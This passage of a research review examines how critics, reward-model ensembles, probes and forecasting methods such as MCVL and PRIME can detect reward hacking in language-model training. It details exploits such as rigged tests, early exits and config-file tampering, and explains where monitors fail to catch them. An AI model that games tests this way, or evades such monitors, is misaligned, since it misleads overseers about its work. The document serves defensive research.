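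EV climbed similarly in other runs. In *Unlocking the Critic*, the critic's EV rose from −32 to about 0.55 by step 800, while its loss fell from 19 to about 0.05. Some of the early change was only the new value head adjusting to the scale of the rewards, as its average prediction went from −5.5 to the average reward within about 20 steps. In *Knowing When to Ask*, EV on held-out attempts passed 0.60 at around step 100 and ended at 0.79 for the larger model, and passed 0.60 at around step 150 and ended at 0.76 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

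The error spike from an exploit found early in training would therefore have to be noticeable while the critic is still improving quickly. This is a problem because hacks can spread within a few dozen steps, as the word "silver" did in Prime Intellect's experiments.

A large hack in a mature run should first lower EV and then raise it. With the reward model from the earlier example, scores for typical responses have a variance of 1. If the critic's EV starts at 0.40 and 1% of responses become hacks scoring 10 that the critic doesn't predict, EV falls to about 0.22. Once the critic learns to predict the hacks, EV rises to about 0.67 at the states where the exploit is visible, because the hacks account for much of the variance and are easy to predict. A monitor that only checked for low EV would miss this second stage.

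With pass/fail rewards, EV can instead drop to almost nothing as the hack takes over. Suppose the policy honestly solves half of the prompts 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. A perfect critic has an EV of 0.19 at the prompt, the highest possible, because the rest of the variance is noise. At a hack rate of 0.90, the pass rates become 0.91 and 0.95, and even a perfect critic's EV falls to 0.006 because the prompts barely differ. EVPO might then stop using the critic even though its predictions are still perfect. The same would happen if the policy learned to solve every prompt honestly.

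EV also doesn't reflect any error that is the same everywhere, because it uses the variance of the errors. If an exploit raised the reward of every response by the same amount, EV wouldn't change. A monitor should also log the average error.

### High rewards and critic loss

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* comes closest to observing a critic's loss during reward hacking. Its method, Preference as Reward (PAR), limits the reward to between 0 and 1:

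$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} = \operatorname{sigmoid}(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for the policy's response and $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its score for a response by the starting model. (The default version averages this over ten reference responses, but one worked about as well.)

The researchers trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on raw scores and on PAR. With raw scores, the critic's loss was much less stable and the policy hacked the reward model. Its scores kept rising while a judge model chose its responses less and less often. Its response to one request for slides about chip design was a nearly meaningless string of technical and aerospace terms. On the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, the final policy trained on raw scores beat the starting model only 0.1% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the policy trained with PAR.

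The paper hypothesizes that the critic's trouble with very large rewards makes the advantages unstable and the policy's updates too aggressive. If so, the critic's errors help cause the damage, and they might grow only after the policy has begun to exploit the reward model. The paper doesn't test whether critic loss rises before hacking does.

Results on a second dataset suggest that an unstable critic may be linked more to collapse than to hacking. Under PPO with raw scores, Gemma2-9B hacked from about step 1,500 to step 2,500. Its reward didn't collapse until around step 2,600, when its win rate fell to zero. Under GRPO, which has no critic, Llama-3.1-8B hacked from about step 1,700 to step 4,200. Its win rate fell from 0.68 to 0.52 while its reward kept rising. Hacking therefore doesn't require an unstable critic, and an alarm based on critic loss might not go off until the collapse, about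 a thousand steps after the hacking began.

Hacks of a reward model can also develop too gradually to cause a spike. In a run with A2C, a simpler actor-critic method, Gemma2-2B's proxy reward rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 over roughly 2,000 steps while its win rate fell. That averages 0.0005 per step, which a critic should be able to track without large prediction errors. The sudden jump to a score of 10 in the earlier example is about the easiest kind of hack for a monitor to detect.

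Bounding the reward makes the critic more stable but removes most of the signal. If the reference response scores 1, the sigmoid turns the typical scores in that example into rewards with an average of 0.5 and a variance of about 0.043. A hack scoring 10 earns almost exactly 1. At a hack rate of 1%, the mean squared error rises from 0.043 to 0.045, compared with a rise from 1.0 to 1.8 without the bound. A developer who uses PAR could still log the raw scores and look for outliers in them.

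Clipping the critic's loss, by contrast, would prolong the spike in error on a hack, because it removes the benefit of moving an estimate by more than a set amount in one update. *Unlocking the Critic* sets this limit at 0.5, so an estimate would need roughly 18 updates to climb from 1 to 10.

### False alarms

Many things other than an exploit can make a critic's error jump. The pattern of the errors can rule out some of them.

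| Cause | Likely pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| New exploit | Large positive errors on a few similar responses | The responses fail a gold check |
| Honest breakthrough | Large positive errors on a few similar responses | The responses pass a gold check |
| New kind of prompt | Errors in both directions, mostly on the new prompts | Errors on older prompts haven't changed |
| New reward scale | Errors shift on almost every response at once | Stored responses now get different scores |
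| Lagging critic | Small errors, mostly of one sign, on many prompts | Errors shrink when the policy's updates pause |

A real breakthrough is the hardest to tell apart from an exploit, and someone has to look at the responses or run a better test. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) suggests a comparison that takes less work, though it applies to whole runs. In a healthy run, training reward and performance on a held-out objective rise together at about the same rate. If held-out performance rises much more slowly, the policy may be exploiting something that doesn't carry over to the held-out objective. Two of the paper's models, trained with four responses per prompt, showed this gap throughout training.

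The gap can also come from ordinary overfitting, and the comparison only works if the held-out measure doesn't share the grader's flaw. A policy that has learned to rewrite test files can do so on new prompts too, and if the same grader scores them, both curves will rise.

Changes of reward scale are common because some training methods rescale rewards continuously. Of two methods compared with PAR, one normalizes each score by a running average and spread, and the other by a running minimum and maximum. One very high-scoring hack could raise the maximum and shift the targets for every later response, so a change of scale can be a sign of hacking.

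A critic that lags behind the policy will often cause false alarms. Pausing the policy's updates helps to identify the lag, but it would also let the critic learn to predict the reward from a new exploit, so the monitor should save the surprising responses first. An exploit differs from lag in that its errors are large and concentrated in a few responses.

A critic's estimates can move outside the possible range even as the critic improves. Between steps 200 and 300, the critic in *Unlocking the Critic* became slightly better at ranking responses, and its EV rose from 0.46 to 0.52. Over the same period, the share of its estimates outside the possible range of 0 to 1 rose from 4% to 56%, and the best threshold for separating correct from incorrect responses rose from 0.46 to 1.08. An alarm on the average estimate would have gone off falsely, but in this case an alarm on EV would not have,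 because EV doesn't change when every estimate is off by the same amount.

### What training dashboards track

Practitioners already watch for trouble in reinforcement learning, mostly with signals that don't involve a critic. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the guide subtitled *What Broke & Why*, reports that most failed runs show signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. The book recommends five signals:

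| Signal | Warning sign | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (how varied the policy's token choices are) | Steady fall from about 0.4 toward 0.05 | Below 0.10 for about 10 steps |
| Reward and its standard deviation | Standard deviation falls toward zero | None given |
| KL divergence (distance from the starting model) | Sudden rise | About 0.5 |
| Gradient norm (size of the policy's update) | Spikes | Clip at 1.0 |
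| Format errors | Rising share of unreadable outputs | None given |

None of these comes from a critic, which is unsurprising in a book mainly about GRPO and its relatives. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) covers PPO as well, but none of its four instruments comes from a critic either. They are reward, KL divergence, the share of policy updates that PPO clips, and response length. Von Csefalvay says that changes in length often come hundreds of steps before more obvious failures. Verma and von Csefalvay both write from experience and don't report how often these signals give false alarms. Verma's figure of 30 to 100 steps also covers failures of all kinds, many of which have nothing to do with hacking.

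Two of Verma's signals, the gradient norm and the standard deviation of the reward, are related to the critic's error. In a PPO run, a poor critic makes the advantages noisier, which can make the gradient norm larger. *EVPO* found high gradient norms on Sokoban during the early period of low EV. The standard deviation of the reward measures the spread of outcomes, and this same spread determines the squared error of a critic that keeps up with the policy. Verma treats a fall in the standard deviation toward zero as a sign that the policy has stopped learning. If the average reward is high, the fall might also mean that a hack now works nearly every time.

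Verma describes a typical pattern of reward hacking between steps 50 and 150: the reward is flat or rising, KL divergence climbs, the outputs turn repetitive or meaningless, and an independent judge's scores fall. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues instead that reward and KL curves can look normal throughout, since the policy can exploit a reward model while KL divergence stays within the set limit, and that only a separate gold evaluation reveals the loss of quality. The two accounts are compatible if KL divergence rises in some hacks but also in many runs without hacking.

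## Disagreement between the critic and the reward model

A monitor can look for disagreement in at least three places. It can compare the critic with the reward model that trains it, or compare a critic that has never trained on a hack with the reward the hack now earns. It can also compare several critics, or several reward models, with one another. These comparisons respond to hacking differently, and a gap that is informative in one can be much less informative in another.

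### A critic and the reward model that trains it

The reward model scores finished responses, so the natural place to compare its score with the critic's value estimate is the last token. The difference there is the critic's last prediction error. It disappears as the critic learns to predict the reward for the hack, even though the responses have not improved. The same happens when the grader is a test suite.

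A critic that starts as a copy of the reward model has the same errors, so the two don't disagree at first. They could come to disagree about padded answers only if training lowered the critic's estimates for long text before the policy began to write it. That disagreement would disappear as padded answers became common.

Comparing the critic's value estimate with the reward model's score partway through a response doesn't help much. Reward models tend to score unfinished text too low, so their scores would differ from a good critic's estimates on nearly every partial response, whether or not it contained a hack.

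### A critic that never trained on the hack

The gap between the critic's estimate and the reward can persist if hacks stay out of the critic's training data. Researchers could freeze a copy of the critic before hacking begins, or train one only on tasks without the loophole. Suppose such a critic gives a useless program with a rigged test an estimate of 0.05. If the program passes and receives a reward of 1, the gap is 0.95, and it stays at 0.95 however often the hack is repeated.

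Real improvement in the policy also widens the gap between a frozen critic's estimates and the reward model's scores, and the critic's estimates at the prompt can't distinguish improvement from hacking. The critic might do better on finished responses, because it could assign a high value to a correct solution even if the policy used to fail that problem. But an unfamiliar kind of correct solution might produce as large a gap as a hack would.

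A surprising reward is a good reason to check a response, but surprise alone is a poor reason to reject it. The closest working example of this approach uses surprise to pick which responses to check, then runs a separate test to decide what to do with them.

### How MCVL works

Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) decides whether an agent should learn from a surprising experience by forecasting how the agent would behave if it did. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) introduces the method for agents that store their experience in a replay buffer and train on random batches from it. Each stored transition records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The agent's critic, $Q_\theta(s,a)$, predicts the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$.

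MCVL adds a small reward model, $R_\psi(s,a)$, which learns to predict the reward for a single step. (In language-model training, the reward model usually is the grader. Here it only learns to predict what the grader will give.)

When a new transition arrives, MCVL compares its reward $r$ with the reward model's prediction $R_\psi(s,a)$. If the two differ by less than a threshold, MCVL adds the transition directly to the buffer. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates (5,000 by default in the gridworld experiments). One copy trains only on the existing buffer, while the other also gets the new transition in every batch.

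Both copies then act from the same starting states, by default in 20 runs of 30 steps each. MCVL scores every run with the live agent's current reward model and critic, which it freezes for the comparison:

$$\hat{G}_n = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_{n-1} + \gamma^n Q_n$$

Here $R_0$ to $R_{n-1}$ are the reward model's predictions for the $n$ steps of the run, and $Q_n$ is the critic's prediction for all later steps. If the copy trained on the new transition scores at least as high on average as the other copy, MCVL adds the transition to the buffer. Otherwise, MCVL discards the transition and resets the environment.

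In a small gridworld called Box Moving, the agent should push a box upward, but a cell at the bottom gives a bonus of 5 when the agent steps on it. The copy of the agent that trains on this bonus learns to collect it repeatedly, which pushes the box down. The frozen reward model learned from earlier data that pushing the box down is bad, and it hasn't learned about the bonus, so it scores this copy lower than the other one. MCVL then discards the transition with the bonus, which also keeps the bonus out of the reward model's training data.

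The researchers also tried a version in which collecting the bonus didn't interfere with pushing the box up. The bonus was still surprising, but MCVL accepted every transition, and the agent learned the best policy. A rule that rejected every surprising reward would have wrongly rejected the bonus.

Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee for the accept-or-reject rule. If the score $\hat{J}$ of each copy is within $\epsilon$ of its true expected return under the intended reward, then accepting a transition can make the forecast policy worse than the alternative by at most $2\epsilon$. The guarantee is very weak if the reward model already overrates a hack, because $\epsilon$ is then large.

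### Seven tasks

The researchers tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with 10 random seeds for each task.

| Task | Intended behaviour | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Push a box upward | Collect a bonus that requires pushing the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell | Cross the cell when no supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes as they dry out | Step on a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
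| Rocks and Diamonds | Put diamonds in the goal area | Flip a switch that makes rocks pay 10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Hold the arm in one small region for 15 steps to get 50 |
| Ant | Walk forward | Hit the ground hard at speed to trigger a sensor fault |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | Run with the front end very low to trigger a sensor fault |

Ordinary agents hacked these tasks. MCVL avoided the hacks and reached about the same true performance as agents trained directly on the intended reward.

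However, in Tomato Watering, MCVL worked only when its forecasts came from a world model that the bucket didn't distort. In the main experiments on every task, the copies acted under the environment's real dynamics. The researchers tried a learned simulation only in Box Moving, where it worked just as well.

MCVL also needs initial data without hacks. For the gridworlds, the researchers removed the loophole and let the agent practise in this safe version. For the robots, data from random movements was enough, since these rarely trigger the hacks. Without this practice in Box Moving, MCVL performed no better than an ordinary agent. After 300 practice steps, it avoided the hack with every seed, even though most agents hadn't yet learned the best policy for the safe version.

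### Why a live check comes too late

A variant that skipped the forecasts and compared the policy's scores before and after each training update didn't reliably prevent hacking, which matters for any monitor based on a live critic. A single update barely changes the agent's behaviour until the critic starts to assign the hack a high value, and by then the critic and the reward model both score it highly. Forecasting helps because the copies change their behaviour before the live critic has learned from the new transition.

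PPO might leave slightly more time to detect hacking. The agents in these experiments choose actions that their critic rates highly, so their behaviour can't change much before the critic does. In PPO, the advantage depends on the reward itself, so a hack that the critic failed to predict gets a large advantage. The policy could become more likely to hack while the critic's estimate is still low, and comparing the policy with that estimate might reveal the shift.

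Another variant rejected every transition with a surprising reward. It lost useful data along with the hacks and never reached the best performance. Checking only surprising transitions worked about as well as checking all of them, so surprise was a good way to choose which transitions to check, though a poor reason to reject them without checking.

It's less clear how much the forecasts contributed. The researchers also froze the reward model after the initial practice, trained the agent on the model's predictions instead of the real rewards, and accepted every transition. The resulting agents did as well as those trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks, so in those tasks a reward model that had never been trained on the hack was enough to protect against it. In Absent Supervisor, though, performance collapsed, and nine of the ten seeds did worse than the worst seed trained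 on the intended reward. In one Ant run, the agent exploited errors in the frozen reward model, and its predicted return rose far above any return it could actually achieve.

MCVL also struggles with unfamiliar situations. It detected hacks less consistently when Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors shown in Absent Supervisor from one to ten, a purely visual change. It would also miss an exploit that its reward model had already learned to score highly. Their example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent repeatedly collected speed boosts instead of finishing the race. If the reward model learns to reward boosts, a policy that only collects them gets a high score.

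Opryshko and colleagues didn't test MCVL on language models, and it would need substantial changes to work there. If the grader is a flawed reward model, the reward is that model's score, so the two would never differ. A developer would need a second model, trained on data without hacks, to predict the grader's scores. Finding such data could be difficult, since a language model may have learned about test tampering before reinforcement learning begins.

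Computation time is another obstacle. On the robot tasks, MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training. With the default gridworld settings, each check takes 10,000 extra updates, whereas the whole *FlashREINFORCE* run with a 30-billion-parameter model took 1,450. Developers could perhaps group surprising responses and run one short pair of forecasts for the whole group. But a group might mix hacks with real breakthroughs, and rejecting it would discard the breakthroughs along with the hacks.

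### Errors that several judges share

Training several reward models and comparing their scores is a way to measure uncertainty. The models are likely to score a response differently when the training data doesn't determine how good it is. But a bias they all learned from the same data produces no disagreement.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much error can stay hidden. Suppose that $J$ judges score responses on a common scale with no fixed offsets between them. Each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. Let $\bar{e}$ be the error in their average score, and let $D$ be the disagreement, defined as the average squared distance between each judge's score and the group's average. Then

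$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J}\,\bigl[1 + (J-1)\rho\bigr], \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{\sigma^2}{J}\,(J-1)(1-\rho)$$

These two quantities add up to $\sigma^2$, so any part of the judges' error that doesn't appear as disagreement remains in their average score. The table shows this for four judges with $\sigma^2 = 1$.

| Correlation between errors | Disagreement | Error variance of the average score |
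|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.925 |

Low disagreement doesn't guarantee accurate scores. The judges in the last row agree closely, but their average is hardly better than a single judge's score. Detecting this requires an outside measure of quality, because every score would be the same if the responses really were that good. Similarly, working out a hack rate from a value estimate requires a separate figure for honest success.

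Optimization makes shared errors worse by searching for them. If a system samples $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest average score, Afrin and Shihab show that, for errors without unusually heavy tails, the selected response's score will on average exceed its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. When the errors are normally distributed, $v$ is the error variance of the average score. For 32 responses and the four judges above, this limit is about 1.3 if their errors are independent and 2.5 if the correlation is 0.9. (A policy in training can search much more widely than this.)

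Real judges seem to share many of their errors. In one of the paper's audits, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In another, which used 32 responses to each grade-school mathematics problem, a panel of five judges overestimated its chosen response less than single judges overestimated theirs, and it chose a correct response slightly more often. But the model that wrote the responses solved only 3% of the problems, so that audit is weak evidence about stronger policies.

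Measuring the shared error takes care because a noisy gold check looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. Two gold checks with independent errors would solve this, but they may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families, whose rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### Uncertainty in reward models and critics

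Developers often use disagreement to make the reward more cautious. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which averages the scores of several reward models and subtracts a penalty proportional to their variance. Keeping several large models loaded takes a lot of memory. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) uses as a baseline a method that needs less, which gives a single reward model several output heads and takes the lowest head's score into account.

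Zhang and colleagues instead estimate uncertainty from one reward model's activations:

$$U(x,y) = b\sqrt{e(x,y)^{\top} M_D^{-1}\, e(x,y)}, \qquad M_D = \lambda I + \sum_{i} e_i e_i^{\top}$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is the last layer's activation vector for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the $e_i$ are the activation vectors of the responses in the preference data, $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes the matrix invertible, and $b$ sets the scale. The uncertainty is high when a response looks unlike those in the preference data. In a synthetic test with known gold rewards, the uncertainty tracked the gap between the proxy and gold rewards and signalled when the policy had begun to exploit the reward model.

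This uncertainty depends on how familiar a response looks, and its formula doesn't use the preference labels. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and a response's activation vector has length 1. If the preference data contains 99 responses with that same vector, the uncertainty is a tenth of what it would be if the data contained nothing similar. If people consistently preferred padded answers in those 99 cases, the reward model would overrate padding and the uncertainty would still be low.

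Such methods assume that the error in the reward is at most some increasing function of the uncertainty, as Singha (2026) states explicitly in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. Singha's method lowers an action's value when five critics disagree about it or when simulated human raters do. In a gridworld with three tempting traps, it cut trap visits by 93.6% compared with an ordinary agent. But the agent's average reward was only 1.23, and reaching the goal was worth 10, so it probably seldom reached the goal either. An agent can avoid traps by avoiding every uncertain reward, including legitimate ones.

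Disagreement between critics has been tested more convincingly in language-model training, although for a different purpose. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) trained a large policy with two small critics and averaged their estimates. At first the second critic barely helped. Both critics had started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same responses, so their estimates were nearly identical. After the researchers split each prompt's responses between the critics, the estimates began to differ.

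This split could help reveal a new exploit. If only one response in a batch contains the exploit, only one critic trains on it, and that critic might then give similar text a higher estimate than the other does. The difference probably wouldn't last. If a batch contains five hacks on different prompts, the chance that all five go to the same critic is only about 6%. Once both critics have trained on plenty of hacks, both will predict high rewards for them.

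Liu and colleagues' method, AsyPPO, uses disagreement between critics to adjust training rather than as a sign of danger. It skips the policy's update at the 20% of states where the critics agree most, on the grounds that the policy has little left to learn there. It also stops encouraging varied token choices at the 20% of states where they disagree most. AsyPPO raised mathematics accuracy over ordinary PPO by more than 6% for a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3% for policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

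The paper doesn't test for hacking, and one of its findings suggests that a monitor would get many false alarms. The tokens on which the critics disagreed most were typically adverbs and interjections that had little to do with the reasoning. A monitor would probably have to average disagreement over a longer stretch, such as an edit to a test file, and compare it with the usual level for similar edits. (One of the forecasting experiments in the next section uses disagreement between judges.)

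### What the score leaves out

A reward model reduces everything it computes about a response to one number. Two methods use information that this number leaves out, one from the policy's activations and the other from the reward model's.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) introduces R2M, a method that feeds the policy's last-layer activations into the reward model so that its scores can adapt as the policy changes. A small attention module combines these activations with the reward model's representation of the response. After each policy update, R2M retrains this module and the output layer and keeps the rest of the reward model frozen.

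On held-out human preferences, the original reward model chose the better response 72.3% of the time. After training with R2M, it did so 77.4% or 78.6% of the time, depending on the policy. R2M also raised the win rate of a version of Llama 3 on a length-adjusted benchmark from 28.4% to 34.5%, but the win rate was only 25.4% when the researchers replaced the policy's activations with random noise. The policy's activations therefore contain information about response quality that the reward model can learn to use. This agrees with the results from value probes, which also came from runs without a critic.

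R2M may not help much against a hack that the reward model already overrates. It trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring responses in each group to the lowest-scoring ones, but those scores come from the reward model itself. If a hack gets the highest score, R2M strengthens the reward model's preference for it. Comparing R2M's scores with the original reward model's wouldn't necessarily reveal this, since the hack would score highly on both.

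In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a policy, the Hacker, to find responses that a frozen reward model overrates. A classifier, the Auditor, uses the activations just before the reward model's output to estimate whether a response is genuine. The Hacker gets a higher reward if it evades the Auditor, and the Auditor keeps training on the Hacker's new hacks.

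The researchers compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits, all of which the reward model had scored above 0.85. The reward model's average score was 0.91 for genuine responses and 0.89 for exploits, so its scores were almost useless for telling them apart. The Auditor's estimated probability that a response was genuine averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave average estimates of 0.78 and 0.34.

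Some of this difference may come from who wrote the responses. The genuine ones were preferred answers from existing datasets, while the Hacker wrote the exploits, so the Auditor may have partly learned to recognize the Hacker's style. But style can't explain all of the difference. When the researchers multiplied a new policy's rewards by a power of the Auditor's estimate, the share of coding responses that gamed the tests fell from 56.9% to 18.4% for Llama 3.1, and the pass rate on held-out tests rose slightly. An Auditor that only recognized text from a trained policy would have lowered the reward for good and bad code alike.

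Averaging several reward models lowered the gaming rate only to 40.6%. Retraining on examples found through disagreement between reward models lowered it to 36.4%. Beigi and colleagues attribute this second method's weakness to biases that the reward models share from their training data. According to Afrin and Shihab's formulas, disagreement can't detect that kind of error.

The Auditor is less reliable on exploits unlike those it trained on. Its average AUC was 0.82 on familiar exploits. When it trained on flattery and was tested on padded answers, or the reverse, its AUC was about 0.75 to 0.77. When one of the two types was test gaming, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62, not far above chance. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) flags responses whose compressed internal representations are statistical outliers. This might help with unfamiliar exploits, but it might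 also flag unusual honest answers.

The Auditor works only on finished responses. A critic that starts as a copy of the reward model has much the same activations at first, and it computes them at every token. An auditor attached to the critic might therefore detect an exploit while the policy is still writing it. This auditor would need regular retraining as the critic changed, as well as examples of exploits, which Beigi and colleagues obtained by deliberately training a policy to hack.

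## Experiments that forecast reward hacking

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language-model critic can warn of reward hacking. A direct test would train a policy with a critic in an environment with a known loophole, record the critic's estimates from the first step, and check whether they changed before hacking became common. The closest work is MCVL, which was tested in gridworlds and on simulated robots, where forecasts worked better than a check on the live critic. But when Opryshko and colleagues made the forecasts too short, by training the copied agents for too few updates, MCVL slowed the learning of the hack without preventing it.

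Researchers have forecast reward hacking in language models using signals other than a critic's value estimates, mostly during GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, neither of which trains a critic. Their results show how early a warning can come and how well a critic would have to perform to be worth using.

### PRIME

PRIME, short for "proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation", is a model's ability to judge whether a solution is correct, predict whether the grader will accept it, and find ways to exploit any difference between the two. The PRIME experiments studied a policy as it learned to hack, which the work on value neurons and POISE did not. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on competitive programming problems.

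The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete test suite with three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, quit before the tests could fail, or add a settings file that changes how the tests run. The policy saw only the problem statement, so it had to find these loopholes by trial and error. A complete test suite provided the gold reward. A response counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy tests and less than 0.1 on the gold tests.

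At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same tasks with finished solutions, some of which were hacks. They asked it whether each solution solved the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and whether there was a concrete way for it to pass the evaluator and still fail the task. Two other models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 to 5. The second question is the closest to what a critic learns.

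Hacking became sustained at around step 164, when the hack rate reached 25% and stayed there for two evaluations in a row. All three measures rose earlier, both in the model's answers and in its activations:

| Measure | Onset in answers | Onset in activations | Lead of answers over hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Step 27 | Step 22 | 137 steps |
| Acceptance by the proxy | Step 47 | Step 43 | 117 steps |
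| Exploit reasoning | Step 103 | Step 96 | 61 steps |

The lead of 137 steps overstates how early the model learned to tell hacks from solutions, because the scoring guide gives a high mark to any clear assessment of correctness, whether or not it is right. At step 40, after this measure had crossed its threshold, the model gave definite opinions on most of a fixed set of hacks, but it defended 82% of the set as correct solutions and recognized only 11% as wrong. By step 200, it defended 14% and recognized 74% as wrong.

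For forecasting, Beigi and colleagues combined the three measures into one score, the share of known hacks on which all three of the model's answers scored at least 4. The score passed 0.35 near step 124, which is 40 steps before sustained hacking. They present 0.35 as a description of these runs, not as a threshold fixed in advance, though nearby thresholds give the same order.

Simpler monitors could also have given a warning before step 164. An alarm set at a 5% hack rate would have gone off sooner than one set at 25%, so the score's lead over hack counting is less than 40 steps. The gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86. Anyone who ran the gold tests regularly might have noticed this divergence at about the time the combined score crossed its threshold.

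Stronger evidence for the score comes from checkpoints with similar current hack rates. The researchers grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by hack rate and by combined score, and measured the hack rate 20 steps later:

| Current hack rate | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 5–15% | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 15–30% | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

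A checkpoint that hardly hacked but had a high score went on to hack more than one that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had a low score. The score therefore helps predict later hacking even when the current hack rate is known. It might help less if the rate's recent history is also known, because a rate that has just risen from 1% to 4% is more worrying than one that has stayed at 4%. The grouping doesn't take that history into account.

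Asking the model about hacks also revealed more than reading its reasoning did. Nearly a third of the exploit reasoning it gave when asked was missing from what it wrote while solving problems.

### Changing the reward and the activations

Around step 180, when the hack rate was 0.40 and the combined score was 0.74, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward. In each of three copies, they closed two of the three loopholes. Hacking shifted to the remaining loophole, which accounted for 85–91% of the hacks. The model's ability to explain the remaining exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit did.

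In another copy, trained on the gold reward, the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the combined score stayed near 0.73. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, the hack rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The high score would have been a false alarm about the model's current behaviour, but it correctly indicated that hacking could return quickly.

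A critic trained alongside the policy would probably behave differently. Once hacks stopped earning reward, the critic would learn to give them low values, which would not show how quickly the behaviour could return. A copy of the critic saved before the reward changed would keep the old estimates but, like any saved copy, would go out of date.

With random rewards, the combined score drifted back toward 0.15, its level in honest models. This suggests that the score depends on a consistent reward and doesn't simply rise with more training.

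To test whether the policy uses what the activations represent, the researchers removed the directions associated with the three measures from the model's activations. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions. Coding accuracy without any evaluator barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.59, whereas removing a direction associated with coding success lowered it to 0.44. The intervention was thus more selective than zeroing value neurons, but the model also wrote fewer programs that passed the proxy and partly solved the task, and more that simply failed.

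### Two limits of PRIME

The questions require a collection of known hacks. Recognizing a finished hack is also easier than inventing one, particularly when the question mentions a limited evaluator, so a capable model might score highly without being likely to hack. Llama 3 8B Instruct ended training with the highest combined score of the models compared, 0.82, but its hack rate was 0.48. The 14-billion-parameter model had a lower score, 0.78, and a higher hack rate, 0.65, so an alarm threshold that works for one model may not work for another.

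The score might miss a loophole outside the collection. Some evidence suggests that the activation measures carry over to new exploits. The probe for exploit reasoning had an AUC of 0.85 in ordinary tests and 0.81 on a family of exploits left out of its training data. But all three families defeat the same kind of test suite, so this is weak evidence that the probe would detect a very different exploit, such as flattering a reward model.

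The other limit is that Beigi and colleagues computed the activation directions from the model's answers at step 200, 36 steps after hacking became sustained, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. Nobody monitoring the run at step 22 could have had those directions, so the activation leads show that the information was present early, but not that a monitor could have found it at the time. The model's answers don't have this problem, because a monitor can ask the questions at any step. For activations, a developer could fairly test early warning by reusing directions from an earlier run of the same model.

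### A probe that did no better than string matching

A much smaller experiment from 2026 shows that a probe can detect hacks almost perfectly and still be useless. A researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO to evaluate arithmetic expressions. A planted bug made the grader also accept the number obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus.

The model never found this bug by itself. To make the hack reachable, the researcher printed the wrong number in the prompt as a hint, included an example that copied it, and lengthened the expressions to eight terms. The hack rate then went from 0 to 1 in about five training steps, while true accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.

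A linear probe on activations averaged over the response separated hacks from honest answers with an AUC of 0.998. However, the hacked response was just the hinted number, so comparing the answer with the hint caught every hack. The size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98.

When the probe used only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, its AUC was 0.565. The activations may still have held information about hacking. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of hacking on every prompt. A perfect estimate would be 50% for every prompt, and its AUC for predicting which responses become hacks would be 0.5, because the outcome depends only on random sampling. A critic's value estimate at the prompt has the same limit.

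The arithmetic probe was meant to predict which response would be a hack, while PRIME's score predicted how often a later version of the policy would hack. The two results are compatible because a policy's hack rate can be predictable even if its individual hacks are not. But the hack in the arithmetic experiment spread so fast that a forecast across training steps would have given very little warning.

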